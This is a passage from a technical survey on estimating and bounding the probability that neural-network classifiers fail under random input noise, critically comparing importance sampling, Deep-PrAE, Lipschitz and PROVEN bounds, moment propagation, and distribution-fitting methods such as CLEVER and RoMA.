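Even the true nearest failure can be a poor guide if the failure region around it is tiny. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) tests for this by measuring how robust the network is to random directions concentrated around the attack's direction. If few of them cause failures, the attack has found an isolated failure that contributes little to p.

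### A missed failure region

Suppose that a network fails when u·x ≥ 4.5 and also when u·x ≤ −4.0. The two regions lie in opposite directions, and

p = Φ(−4.5) + Φ(−4.0) = 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ + 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ = 3.5 × 10⁻⁵.

An attack happens to find the farther region, and the assessor centres the proposal there. With 10,000 samples, the estimate will almost certainly be close to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 2%, even though the true value is ten times higher.

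The estimator is still unbiased, but the nearer region lies 8.5 standard deviations from the centre of the proposal, so a sample lands there with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. Such a sample would have a weight of at least 10¹² and make the estimate far too large. These overestimates keep the estimator's expected value correct, but they are too rare to see in practice. The true relative variance per sample is about 3.5 × 10¹⁷, while the value estimated from the samples is 5. Repeating the run with new random numbers gives the same wrong answer.

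*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version for failures at distances γ and kγ in opposite directions, with a proposal centred on the first. When k is below 3, the true relative variance grows exponentially with γ, but with high probability the estimate covers only the first region and its error looks small. When k is above 3, the missed region is too improbable to matter. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) reports the same problem for four symmetric regions, where the estimate from a sampler aimed at one region settles at a quarter of the true probability.

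Checking for a few dominant weights does not help either. *Monte-Carlo acceleration* (2017) warns that even weights do not guarantee that the estimate has converged. In the two-region example, the weights look even because no sample reaches the nearer region.

If the assessor knows both regions, they can draw half of the samples around each centre and use the density of this mixture as g, which gives a typical error of 10% with about 810 samples. Drawing a tenth of the samples from the input model also helps, because no weight can then exceed 10. This prevents the extreme jumps but rarely exposes the mistake, because 1,000 plain samples have only a 3% chance of hitting the nearer region.

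The hard part is finding all the failure regions. An image classifier has at least one possible failure region for each wrong class, so an assessor should run a separate attack towards each of these classes and include every point found. This can still miss regions when a class has several. Structural reliability research has steadily produced methods for exploring many regions at once. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses heavy-tailed proposals and chooses the number of mixture components as it runs. One of its test problems has only two inputs and three failure regions, and adaptive samplers easily overlook the third. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines adaptive importance sampling with the staged approach of splitting. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event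 Simulation* (2026) also addresses separate regions, but describes plain sampling as the most robust method because it assumes nothing about the problem.

### An upper bound from a learned failure set

Arief, Huang and colleagues aim for an upper bound that stays valid when the sampler has reached only part of the failure set. Their method, Deep-PrAE, uses dominating points. For standard Gaussian noise, these are the smallest set of points such that every failing input x satisfies a·(x − a) ≥ 0 for at least one point a in the set. Each point a has a plane through it, perpendicular to the line from the origin to a, and every failure lies on or beyond at least one of these planes. A flat boundary has one dominating point, the two-region example has two, and a boundary that curves all the way around the input has infinitely many. A mixture of Gaussians centred on all the dominating points is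 provably efficient under some conditions on the regions.

Deep-PrAE has two stages:

1. Collect labelled samples, both failures and successes, with any method. Train a small neural network to separate them, then shift its threshold until the set it labels as failing is large enough to contain every true failure.
2. Find the dominating points of this learned set one after another by mathematical optimisation. Sample from the mixture around them and estimate the probability of the learned set.

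Since the learned set contains the true failure set, its probability is at least p. Sampling error can still push the estimate below p, but with enough samples, the probability that it falls below (1 − ε)p is guaranteed to be at most δ.

The guarantee that no failure lies outside the learned set depends on a strong assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which says that if an input fails, every input at least as extreme in all coordinates fails too. It follows that if an input is safe, the whole rectangle between the origin and that input is safe. The learned set must include everything outside these rectangles. The assumption is plausible for some physical hazards, such as harder braking by the car in front, but hard to defend for pixel noise, where a further change can restore the right label. The method also requires Gaussian noise, or something close to it, and a complete list of dominating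 points.

Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE on a problem with two inputs, two dominating points and probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Cross-entropy sampling with a single Gaussian found only one of the points and underestimated p by about half, although its estimated relative error was below 5% in most settings. Splitting gave estimates that were 30–40% too low. Deep-PrAE gave valid bounds even though its first stage used samples from the faulty cross-entropy run. Using the rectangles directly, without the trained network, produced 64 dominating points instead of two and bounds up to a hundred times looser.

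A second test simulated one car following another, with 15 random inputs and a fixed formula as the driver. Splitting and cross-entropy sampling with one Gaussian both gave stable estimates, but their estimates were lower than those of two richer samplers. The richer samplers count only actual crashes, so the lower estimates were probably too low.

### Results on a traffic-sign classifier

In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues drop the upper bound to get closer to p. Their version, Deep IS, uses the learned set only to place the proposal. In the final average, it counts a sample as a failure only if the tested network fails on it.

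They applied both methods to MicronNet, a traffic-sign classifier with 98.7% accuracy, using 32 × 32 pixel images with Gaussian noise. The failure probability was about 9 × 10⁻⁴ at a noise level of 0.3 per pixel and 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.2. The table gives the number of samples they report for a 10% relative error, and the ratio of each result to the plain estimate.

| Method | Samples, noise 0.3 | Result ÷ plain | Samples, noise 0.2 | Result ÷ plain |
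|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 90,239 | 1 | 18.2 million | 1 |
| Deep IS | 44,204 | 0.91 | 418,983 | 1.02 |
| Deep-PrAE | 21,203 | 10.0 | 118,370 | 14.3 |

At the lower noise level, Deep IS needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The close agreement between their estimates is partly luck. With p = 2 × 10⁻⁶, 18.2 million plain samples contain about 36 failures, so the reference value has a typical error of 17%.

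The sample counts also exclude the 72-hour search for dominating points. Plain sampling actually needs about 50 million samples for a typical error of 10% at this p, which would take about 42 hours at the 0.003 seconds per sample that Baluta and colleagues report for much larger classifiers. For this network, plain sampling would have been both faster and safer.

After 72 hours, the search had found 100 of a much larger number of dominating points, and the proposal distribution used only those. Deep IS could therefore have missed failure regions, and Arief and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantee is much weaker than Deep-PrAE's.

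The Deep-PrAE bound is not reliable here either. With 1,024 pixels, the chance that one random noise pattern is smaller than another in every pixel is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, so the rectangles cover almost none of the input space. Under the strict rule, the learned set would include nearly every noise pattern and the bound would be close to 1. The reported bounds of 10 and 14 times p probably come from a looser rule. If so, they held in these two tests but are not guaranteed to hold in others.

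An extended study, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), confirms that the bound rapidly becomes more conservative as the number of inputs grows. Collecting the first-stage samples in batches, each near the dominating points of the previous learned set, reduced the bound from 14.3 to 9.5 times p but required more samples. The study also reports that Deep IS needs up to 659 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the rarest failures. Plain sampling was too slow to run at that noise level, so this figure relies on a calculated sample size for plain sampling. There was also no plain-sampling estimate to check whether Deep IS had missed a region.

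## Bounding the failure probability from the network's weights and slopes

Importance sampling can miss a failure region if no sample reaches it, but a bound calculated from the network's weights covers every failure region, including undiscovered ones. The bound depends on how steeply the score can rise between the inputs the assessor has checked, which is hard to establish. A cautious estimate of this slope often makes the bound too large to be useful, while an estimate based on measured slopes can make it far too small.

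### The Cramér–Chernoff bound

Suppose that the average score under noise lies a distance t below zero, so that the network fails when the score exceeds its average by t or more. For any λ > 0,

p = P(s(X) − E[s(X)] ≥ t) ≤ E[exp(λ(s(X) − E[s(X)]))] / exp(λt).

This holds because the exponential inside the expectation is at least exp(λt) on every failing input and positive everywhere else. The assessor can choose the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. CC-Cert, Pautov and colleagues' method, estimates the expectation from samples, so its estimate can be too low. A limit on the slope of the score gives a guaranteed bound instead.

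The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for any two inputs. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a classical theorem limits the expectation to exp(λ²L²σ²/2), its value for a linear function of slope L. The best choice is then λ = t/(L²σ²), which gives

p ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²σ²)).

In the linear example, L = σ = 1 and t = 4.75, so the bound is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, about 12 times the true failure probability. The bound's formula does not include the number of inputs.

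The distance t must be measured from the average score under noise, not from the score of the clean input. Take the earlier network that fails at every point 4.75 or more from the origin, with s(x) = ‖x‖ − 4.75. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its clean score is −4.75, as in the linear example. With 784 inputs, however, its average score is about +23 and nearly every disturbance causes a failure. Using the clean score in the formula would give a bound of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on the failure probability.

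The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues used, gives a sharper version. If the median score lies a distance t below zero, then

p ≤ Φ(−t/(Lσ)),

which is exact in the linear example. A few samples are enough to locate the median. With 1,000 samples, an assessor who knows for certain that L = 1 can typically show that p is below 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence. Plain sampling needs 2.9 million samples without a failure for the same bound.

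Both formulas extend to some other kinds of noise. For correlated Gaussian noise, σ² becomes the largest variance in any direction, which is 8.83 in the earlier case of 784 pixels with a correlation of 0.01. Uniform noise of half-width w can be written as a function of standard Gaussian noise, and the slope of that function is at most 0.80w, so the formulas hold with σ = 0.80w.

### Calculating a Lipschitz constant

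For a ReLU network, the simplest guaranteed value of L is the product of the layers' operator norms. A layer's operator norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. The product is usually larger than necessary because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

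The bound is very sensitive to L. In the linear example, doubling L raises the Cramér–Chernoff bound from 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.06, and quadrupling L raises it to 0.49.

Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, calculate L for a limited region instead. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, and its Lipschitz constant is the slope of the steepest piece. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so their algorithm, PROLIP, does not list them. It works as follows:

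1. Start with a box of inputs to a generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures, and compute a box that contains all the resulting pictures.
2. Pass this second box through the classifier layer by layer, and find a lower and an upper limit for every partial derivative. If a ReLU may be either on or off, allow for both.
3. Build a matrix from the largest absolute value of each derivative and take its operator norm as the upper limit on L.
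4. Calculate the probability that two random inputs to the generator both fall into the first box.

They ran PROLIP on a digit classifier and on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, with five random boxes of each size. The last column below gives the largest σ at which the sharper formula still yields a bound of about one in a million if the median score is −10.

| Classifier | Limit on L, smallest boxes | Limit on L, larger boxes | Largest usable σ, larger boxes |
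|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 layers | 11 to 18 | 115 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 180,000 to 330,000 | 420,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 5.3 to 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The values for the digit classifier could support a useful bound, but those for the CIFAR-10 classifiers could not. Computing over a smaller region helps only when the region is tiny. The smallest boxes extend 0.00001 in each direction, while boxes extending 0.001 give the same limit as boxes extending 0.1. Mangal and colleagues explain that at these two larger sizes, the box of pictures covers the classifier's whole input space.

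They aimed to prove probabilistic Lipschitzness, the requirement from 2019 that two nearby inputs from the real-world distribution nearly always lead to nearby outputs. They sketch a search that collects boxes in which L is small enough and all the pictures are close together, then adds up the boxes' probabilities. They did not implement this search, and it would scale very badly. The generator takes 100 random numbers, so a box extending 0.1 in each direction around a typical point has a probability of about 10⁻¹³¹.

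The sketch also keeps a running estimate of the conditional probability by dividing the probability of the successful boxes by that of all examined boxes with close pictures. This estimate is too high if the search examines well-behaved boxes first, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound.

### Slopes measured at the training points

Guaranteed values of L are so large that measured slopes are an attractive alternative. Couellan's *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Feed-forward Neural Networks* uses the slopes at the training points in a Cramér–Chernoff formula for the probability that the output moves far from its nominal value. The formula also implies a condition on the network, which Couellan adds to the training loss as a penalty to favour networks with smaller predicted deviations.

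Anderson and Sojoudi object that limits on how far the outputs move do not immediately certify robustness. For a classifier, an assessor must also compare the movement with the gap between the class scores. Applying the method directly to s would make this comparison.

A more serious problem is that the slopes at the training points do not limit the slopes between them, so an estimate of L from those points can be too low. Because the exponent is inversely proportional to L², using half the true value of L makes the exponent four times too large, and a reported bound of 10⁻⁸ should have been 10⁻².

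A single ReLU can cause an error of this kind. Write v = u·x for the part of the noise that matters in the linear example, and let

s(x) = v − 6.07 + 9 · max(0, v − 3).

The slope is 1 for v below 3 and 10 above it. At the clean input the measured slope is 1, and the Cramér–Chernoff formula gives 10⁻⁸. But the score reaches zero at v = 3.31, so the true failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is 47,000 times the formula's result. Measuring slopes at noisy copies of the input may not help, because only one copy in 741 falls on the steep part. With the correct L = 10, the formula gives 83%, a valid bound but too loose to be useful.

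CLEVER, which the next section describes, tries to extrapolate from sampled slopes to the largest one.

Couellan reports that the method estimates the observed robustness very well on various public datasets. *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Deep Neural Networks*, the earlier version for dense networks, reached the same conclusion on three regression datasets. These results are good evidence that the formula works as a point estimate for the failure rates in those tests, but weak evidence about failures too rare to measure by sampling. In the example above, deviations of up to three standard deviations would agree perfectly with a slope of 1.

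A very close match between the estimate and the observed failure rate would suggest that the formula is not an upper bound. For a linear function and a threshold of two standard deviations, the Cramér–Chernoff bound is 13.5%, while the true probability is 2.3%. If t is measured from the median, no function with the same Lipschitz constant exceeds the threshold more often than the linear one, so the gap for other functions is at least as wide. An estimate that matches the observed rate must therefore use a slope below L or correct for the looseness in some other way.

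The training penalty may improve the network but make the estimate less reliable. If training reduces the slopes at the training points, slopes measured at those points may no longer represent the rest of the input space. Measuring them at fresh inputs would be a better test. Grandvalet and colleagues had earlier suggested combining noise with a smoothness penalty in *Noise Injection*, where they derived tail bounds for a network's training cost under Gaussian noise. Their bounds assume that the network is smooth everywhere, which measurements at single points can't establish.

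### PROVEN's linear bounds

PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues, keeps the certainty that measured slopes give up. It uses bound propagation, which computes limits on the network's outputs layer by layer for every input in a region. Let g(x) be the margin by which the right class beats one particular wrong class, and let the region be a box of half-width ε around the clean input x₀. The procedure is:

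1. Calculate a lower and an upper limit on the input to each ReLU over the whole box.
2. Enclose each ReLU between two straight lines that are valid within those limits.
3. Combine the lines of all layers into a linear function A·x + d that is at most g(x) everywhere in the box, and a similar one that is at least g(x).
4. Calculate how often the lower function falls to zero or below. This is an upper limit on the probability of failing against that class.

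For example, if the input z to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, the output lies between 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). The gap between these two lines is 0.75. Doubling both limits doubles the gap to 1.5. A ReLU that cannot switch anywhere in the box has no gap.

The last step is simple because A·X is a weighted sum of the noise in each pixel. Let μ = A·x₀ + d be the value of the lower function at the clean input, and suppose that μ is positive. If the pixels are independent and their noise is symmetric and stays within the box, Hoeffding's inequality gives

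P(g(X) ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖²)).

With only a few inputs, the distribution of the sum can be calculated exactly. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, including correlated noise, the formula is

P(g(X) ≤ 0) ≤ Φ(−μ / √(AᵀΣA)).

The experiments did not treat Gaussian noise carefully enough. The noise has no upper limit, but the linear functions are valid only inside the box. Weng and colleagues set the standard deviation to at most a third of ε so that 99.7% of the noise stays inside, but that figure applies to a single pixel. With 784 independent pixels, all of them stay inside in only 12% of noisy pictures, and there is no guarantee for the other 88%. A valid bound has to add the probability that at least one pixel leaves the box. Keeping that probability below one in a million requires ε to be at least 6.1 standard deviations.

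### Gains over worst-case certificates

A worst-case certificate requires μ to exceed ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If PROVEN allows a failure probability of 0.01%, it requires only that μ exceed 4.3ε‖A‖. With 784 equal weights, this threshold is 6.5 times lower, so one might expect PROVEN to certify much stronger noise.

The measured gains are smaller. The table gives the largest half-width that Weng and colleagues could certify using lines that adapt to each ReLU, averaged over ten images. In the columns headed 99.99% and 5%, PROVEN guarantees that the prediction stays the same with at least the probability shown in the heading.

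| Network (layers × units) | Worst case | 99.99% | Gain | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 × 20 | 0.0275 | 0.0491 | 79% | 0.0531 |
| Digits, 2 × 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76% | 0.0582 |
| Digits, 4 × 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 34% | 0.0130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 16% | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 11% | 0.0021 |

The gain requires almost no extra computation, since computing the worst-case certificate already produces the linear functions. But for the CIFAR-10 networks, the certified noise is less than one of the 255 grey levels, and with simpler linear bounds on each ReLU, the gain on these networks drops to 1.6%.

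The last column shows that accepting a 95% chance of failure instead of 0.01% hardly increases the certified noise. The limiting factor is therefore the gap between the lines for each ReLU, rather than the probability calculation. Wider noise lets more ReLUs switch and widens these gaps, and later layers amplify them. Beyond a certain noise level, the lower function falls below zero even at the clean input.

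Anderson and Sojoudi make this criticism of PROVEN and attribute the problem to the worst-case technique it uses. In the comparison described earlier, PROVEN's guaranteed margin for a digit classifier was −111 at noise of up to 0.05. Doubling the noise lowered the guaranteed margin to −729, but lowered the smallest sampled margin only from 34 to 31. Reducing the required probability from 99.9% to 75% raised the guaranteed margin at 0.05 only to −107. For linear classifiers, which have no ReLUs to cause a gap, the two methods gave similar margins at low noise and certified the same noise levels.

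They also report exact worst-case results for the two smallest digit classifiers. The smallest change that causes a failure averages about 0.07 per pixel, and p is zero below that level. PROVEN certifies at most 0.053 for the first network and 0.040 for the second, even when it only has to guarantee a 5% chance of survival. Its gain over the older certificates therefore recovers part of what they lost through loose lines, and does not show how much random noise the networks can withstand.

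Sampling methods can certify robustness to much stronger noise. Anderson (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, certified digit classifiers for noise nearly 50 times wider than the leading method at the time could handle. However, the result holds with high confidence, not certainty.

Anderson and Sojoudi combine the two approaches by drawing random samples, running the first few layers exactly, and replacing the later layers with linear bounds. On randomly weighted networks with up to 25 layers, this cut the sampling time by nearly two orders of magnitude and lowered the certified margin only slightly. The method is worth considering when the network is slow to run, but the linear bounds still require the noise to stay within a known region.

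Another combination learns a linear approximation of the margin from samples. Anderson and Sojoudi compared their method with DeepPAC, which works this way, and found that DeepPAC's margins became looser as the noise grew. DeepPAC also needs many more samples, because it has to learn a weight for every input and every wrong class. For 784 pixels, ten classes, a failure probability of 0.001 and an allowed error of 10⁻⁵, its formula gives about 14 million samples, compared with 25,026 for Anderson and Sojoudi's method.

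### Passing means and variances through the layers

Moment propagation gives up guarantees in exchange for speed. It describes the noise by its mean and covariance and calculates how each layer changes them. For a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, the rule is exact: a mean μ becomes Wμ + b and a covariance Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. If the input to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, the mean of its output is

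μΦ(μ/√v) + √v · φ(μ/√v),

where φ is the standard normal density. For μ = 0 and v = 1 this is 0.40, the same shift that clipping causes in a black pixel. Similar formulas give the variances and covariances.

After the first ReLU layer, the values are no longer Gaussian, so applying the formula again in the next layer is an approximation. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, give exact formulas for the output's mean and variance, but only for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* passes whole distributions through the network to find how input uncertainty affects the uncertainty of its predictions. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) studies the same problem for a fixed network and mentions an application in climate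 modelling, where networks replace slow simulations.

To obtain a failure probability, the assessor usually treats the final score as Gaussian. If its mean lies 4.75 standard deviations below zero, the estimate is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. But other distributions with the same mean and variance can have a failure probability anywhere from zero to 4.2%.

Such errors can occur without an unusual distribution, as in the earlier example with one ReLU. The score in that example has a mean of −6.07 and a standard deviation of 1.02. The steep part hardly affects either number, because the noise rarely reaches it. A Gaussian with the exact mean and variance gives a failure probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, about 340,000 times too low. The Gaussian approximation can also err on the safe side by overestimating the failure probability, for instance if the score levels off before it reaches zero.

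Moment propagation is therefore better suited to estimating typical errors than rare failures. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution* (2025) encloses a general network between two ReLU networks to derive guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the output's distribution function. Competing methods do not provide this guarantee.

### Cumulant propagation

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, hopes to estimate the probability of rare events by analysing the network itself. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes methods that do not evaluate the network on particular inputs. The motivating case is an AI engineering assistant that might cause a catastrophe on very rare inputs, which ordinary testing and training against known failures could both miss.

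The clearest result for feed-forward networks is about averages. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends moment propagation to cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and variance and goes on to measure skew and heavy tails. For wide networks with random weights, this method estimated the expected loss more accurately than random sampling with the same amount of computation. The paper conjectures that a method based on a network's internal workings can match any other estimation procedure if it also has access to the training history.

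This does not yet give an assessor a way to estimate small failure probabilities. Training creates structure that random weights lack, and a method can estimate an average accurately but still get the tail wrong. An error of 0.001 in an average may be negligible, but it is 1,000 times larger than a failure probability of one in a million. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for rare outputs directly on small language models and found that importance sampling performed better than extrapolating from the network's internal values.

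## Extrapolating from a distribution fitted to samples

Analysing a network's weights rarely gives a useful value for a very small failure probability, and counting failures takes millions of runs. A much cheaper approach assumes that some measured quantity follows a familiar distribution:

1. Draw a few hundred or a few thousand disturbed inputs and measure a quantity for each, such as the score s(x).
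2. Fit a named distribution, for example a normal one, to the measurements.
3. Run a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the measurements deviate from the fitted distribution by more than chance would explain.
4. Read the failure probability off the tail of the fitted distribution. Some methods instead use its upper end point to calculate a safe distance, within which the network should never fail.

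An assessor who extrapolates from a fitted distribution can obtain a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ from 1,000 samples that contain no failures. For the same samples, the exact binomial upper bound, which assumes no distribution shape, is 4.6 × 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. The reduction from that bound to 10⁻⁹ comes from the assumed shape.

### Three distributions that fit the same samples

The table compares three bell-shaped distributions for the score, all with the same mean and standard deviation. Student's t has heavier tails than the normal distribution, and the beta distribution ends 3.74 standard deviations from the mean. The last two columns give p if failures start 4.75 or 6 standard deviations above the mean.

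| Distribution | Samples in 1,000 beyond 2 | Samples in 1,000 beyond 3 | p, failures from 4.75 | p, failures from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 23 | 1.3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Student's t, 20 degrees of freedom | 24 | 2.5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Symmetric beta | 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The cumulative curves of the t and beta distributions differ from the normal curve by about one percentage point at most. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the samples and the fitted curve, and with 1,000 samples it rejects a normal fit only if that gap reaches about 2.8 points. All three fits will therefore usually pass, but at 4.75 standard deviations the t distribution gives a failure probability 33 times higher than the normal, and the beta distribution gives zero.

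A more sensitive test does not solve the problem. If any distribution with p = 10⁻⁶ passes the test, moving one ten-thousandth of its probability from the middle to the failing side makes p about a hundred times larger. The chance that at least one of 1,000 samples comes from the moved part is 9.5%, so the probability that a test rejects the distribution rises by at most 9.5 percentage points, even if the test gives extra weight to the tails.

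Neural networks can behave differently in the tail than in the bulk of the distribution, because some ReLUs may switch only under rare disturbances. In 26% of runs of the earlier example with one ReLU, none of the 1,000 samples reaches the steep part of the score. The scores then look normally distributed, and the fitted failure probability is around 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the true value is 4.7 × 10⁻⁴.

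### CLEVER's estimate of a safe distance

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, an early method of this kind that could handle large image classifiers. It estimates how far an input can move in any direction without the network failing. If the estimate is right, p is zero for all noise that stays within that distance.

As for PROVEN, let g(x) be the margin over one wrong class. If g has Lipschitz constant L within a ball of radius R around the input x₀, the network cannot fail against that class at any distance below g(x₀)/L or R, whichever is smaller. Only L is unknown, and CLEVER estimates it from sampled slopes:

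1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 and calculate the length of the gradient of g at each.
2. Keep the largest value, and repeat until there are 500 of these maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, so a is the highest value it allows.
4. Use a as the estimate of L.

The choice of distribution comes from extreme value theory. If the rescaled maximum of a batch converges to a fixed distribution as the batch grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit. The theorem does not establish whether 1,024 points per batch are enough. It also does not strictly apply to ReLU networks, whose gradient takes only finitely many values, one for each linear piece. If a steep region fills one ten-millionth of the ball, all 512,000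 points miss it in 95% of runs, so the fitted end point describes only the less steep part.

The fits looked good, as a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected the reverse Weibull distribution for very few images. But some of the estimated distances were too long. The true safe distance can be no longer than the distance of a successful attack, yet for the photograph classifier Inception-v3, CLEVER's estimate exceeded the distance of one strong attack on 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small in these cases. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, the estimate exceeded the attack distance on at most 4% of the images.

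The worst overestimate in their tables is for a small CIFAR-10 network, with the most likely wrong class as the target. The estimate averaged 0.599, but the attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.262. Stronger attacks might reveal further overestimates.

### Gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, describes how gradient masking can make the CLEVER estimate almost arbitrarily wrong. Gradient masking is any change to a network, deliberate or not, that makes its gradients useless for finding failures.

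Suppose a vulnerable network first rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 1/255. This hardly changes the image, and the network remains vulnerable. But the rounding function has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jumps, and random points almost never land on a jump, so all the sampled gradients are zero. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and returns its maximum possible distance, the radius of the ball.

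CLEVER is meant only for functions with a limited slope, which a staircase does not have. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which limits the slope. Making the ramps narrower can reduce the chance of sampling one as far as desired. Numerical rounding can have a similar effect by accident, for instance when a saturated unit's gradient becomes exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, and Goodfellow points out that an estimate of a bound is not itself a bound.

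Webb and colleagues cite Goodfellow for the claim that CLEVER's estimates often exceed a known upper limit. Goodfellow gives a constructed example but no measurements, so the attack results in CLEVER's own paper are better evidence.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the method is for designers who know how their network processes its input. They calculate gradients from the raw class scores, which avoids saturation in the final conversion to probabilities. If the network starts with a rounding step, they ignore that step's slope and use the gradient of the rest of the network at the rounded input.

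They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet photographs. For the most likely wrong class, the average estimated distance fell from 0.142 without masking to 0.102 when they reduced the colour values from 8 bits to 3, and to 0.115 with JPEG compression. So neither kind of masking inflated the estimate.

This solves the problem only when the assessor knows about the masking, which Goodfellow had already thought possible. The corrected estimate is also not a guaranteed distance for the network with rounding. With 3-bit colour, changing a pixel by one grey level can make the rounded value jump by 32 levels, which the slope of the rest of the network does not account for.

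### RoMA's tail probabilities

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, fit a distribution to the network's confidence, which gives a probability instead of a distance. For each noisy copy of an image, they record the highest probability that the network assigns to any wrong class. They count a failure only if this value exceeds a threshold, usually 60%, because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low. RoMA then works as follows:

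1. Check whether the recorded values are normally distributed, using the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails.
2. If they are not, replace each value y with (y^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln y if λ = 0. This is the Box–Cox transform, and software picks the λ that makes the values most nearly normal. Then repeat the test.
3. If the values pass, calculate how many standard deviations z the threshold lies above the mean, after transforming the threshold in the same way. Report Φ(z) as the probabilistic robustness.
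4. If the values fail again, stop without giving a score.

In one example, λ is 0.534 and the transformed values have a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The threshold of 0.6 becomes −0.447, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the failure probability is about 10⁻⁴.

The threshold can leave common errors uncounted. For another image, the recorded values have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, and RoMA gives a robustness of 95.91%. The network always predicts a class whose probability is above one half. According to the same fitted distribution, a wrong class exceeds one half in about 49% of the noisy copies, so the network mislabels at least that many.

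Levy and Katz used RoMA to evaluate a convolutional network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with 1,000 noisy copies per image and noise of up to 0.04 per pixel. This took 37 minutes. The average failure probability ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. At these rates, the roughly one million samples per class should contain thousands of failures, so an assessor could estimate the rates by counting, without fitting a distribution. The experiment therefore does not test extrapolation to rare failures, although the paper uses the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour as its model.

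Without the transform, fewer than 13% of the images passed the normality test. With it, RoMA returned a score for 90.48% of the images in this experiment and for 82% of the runs in another that varied the noise size. Some of the missing scores may be due to chance, because the test's strict setting rejects about 15% of samples drawn from a normal distribution.

The average excludes images without a score, so it overstates robustness if those images are less robust than the others. The class averages imply an overall failure probability of about 1.6%. If the network always failed on the unscored images, the true average would be about 11%. Levy and Katz suspect that the transform fails mostly when the noise is very small or very large, which suggests that the unscored images are not a random selection.

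The RoMA paper suggests drawing more samples or evaluating other inputs when the method gives no score. Switching to other inputs makes the selection problem worse. Drawing more samples lets the test detect smaller deviations, so an assessor is more likely to get a pass by drawing fewer.

Levy and Katz also write that the Anderson–Darling test "guarantees the soundness" of the scores. It cannot, because a test on 1,000 samples has almost no power to detect a change in the tail that affects one disturbance in 10,000. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a certification framework for AI regulation, nonetheless uses RoMA with the same test and transform.

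### gRoMA's class averages

In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extend the method from single images to whole classes. They run RoMA on 100 images of a class, skip those that the network misclassifies without noise, and average the scores. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The aeroplane images all showed Airbus A320s, so this class had an easier test than the others.

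gRoMA also gives an error margin, based on Hoeffding's inequality. For the class with the largest statistical error, the stated chance of an error above 5 percentage points is less than 0.16%. But 5 points is about ten times the largest estimated failure probability, 0.48%, and much more than the differences between the classes.

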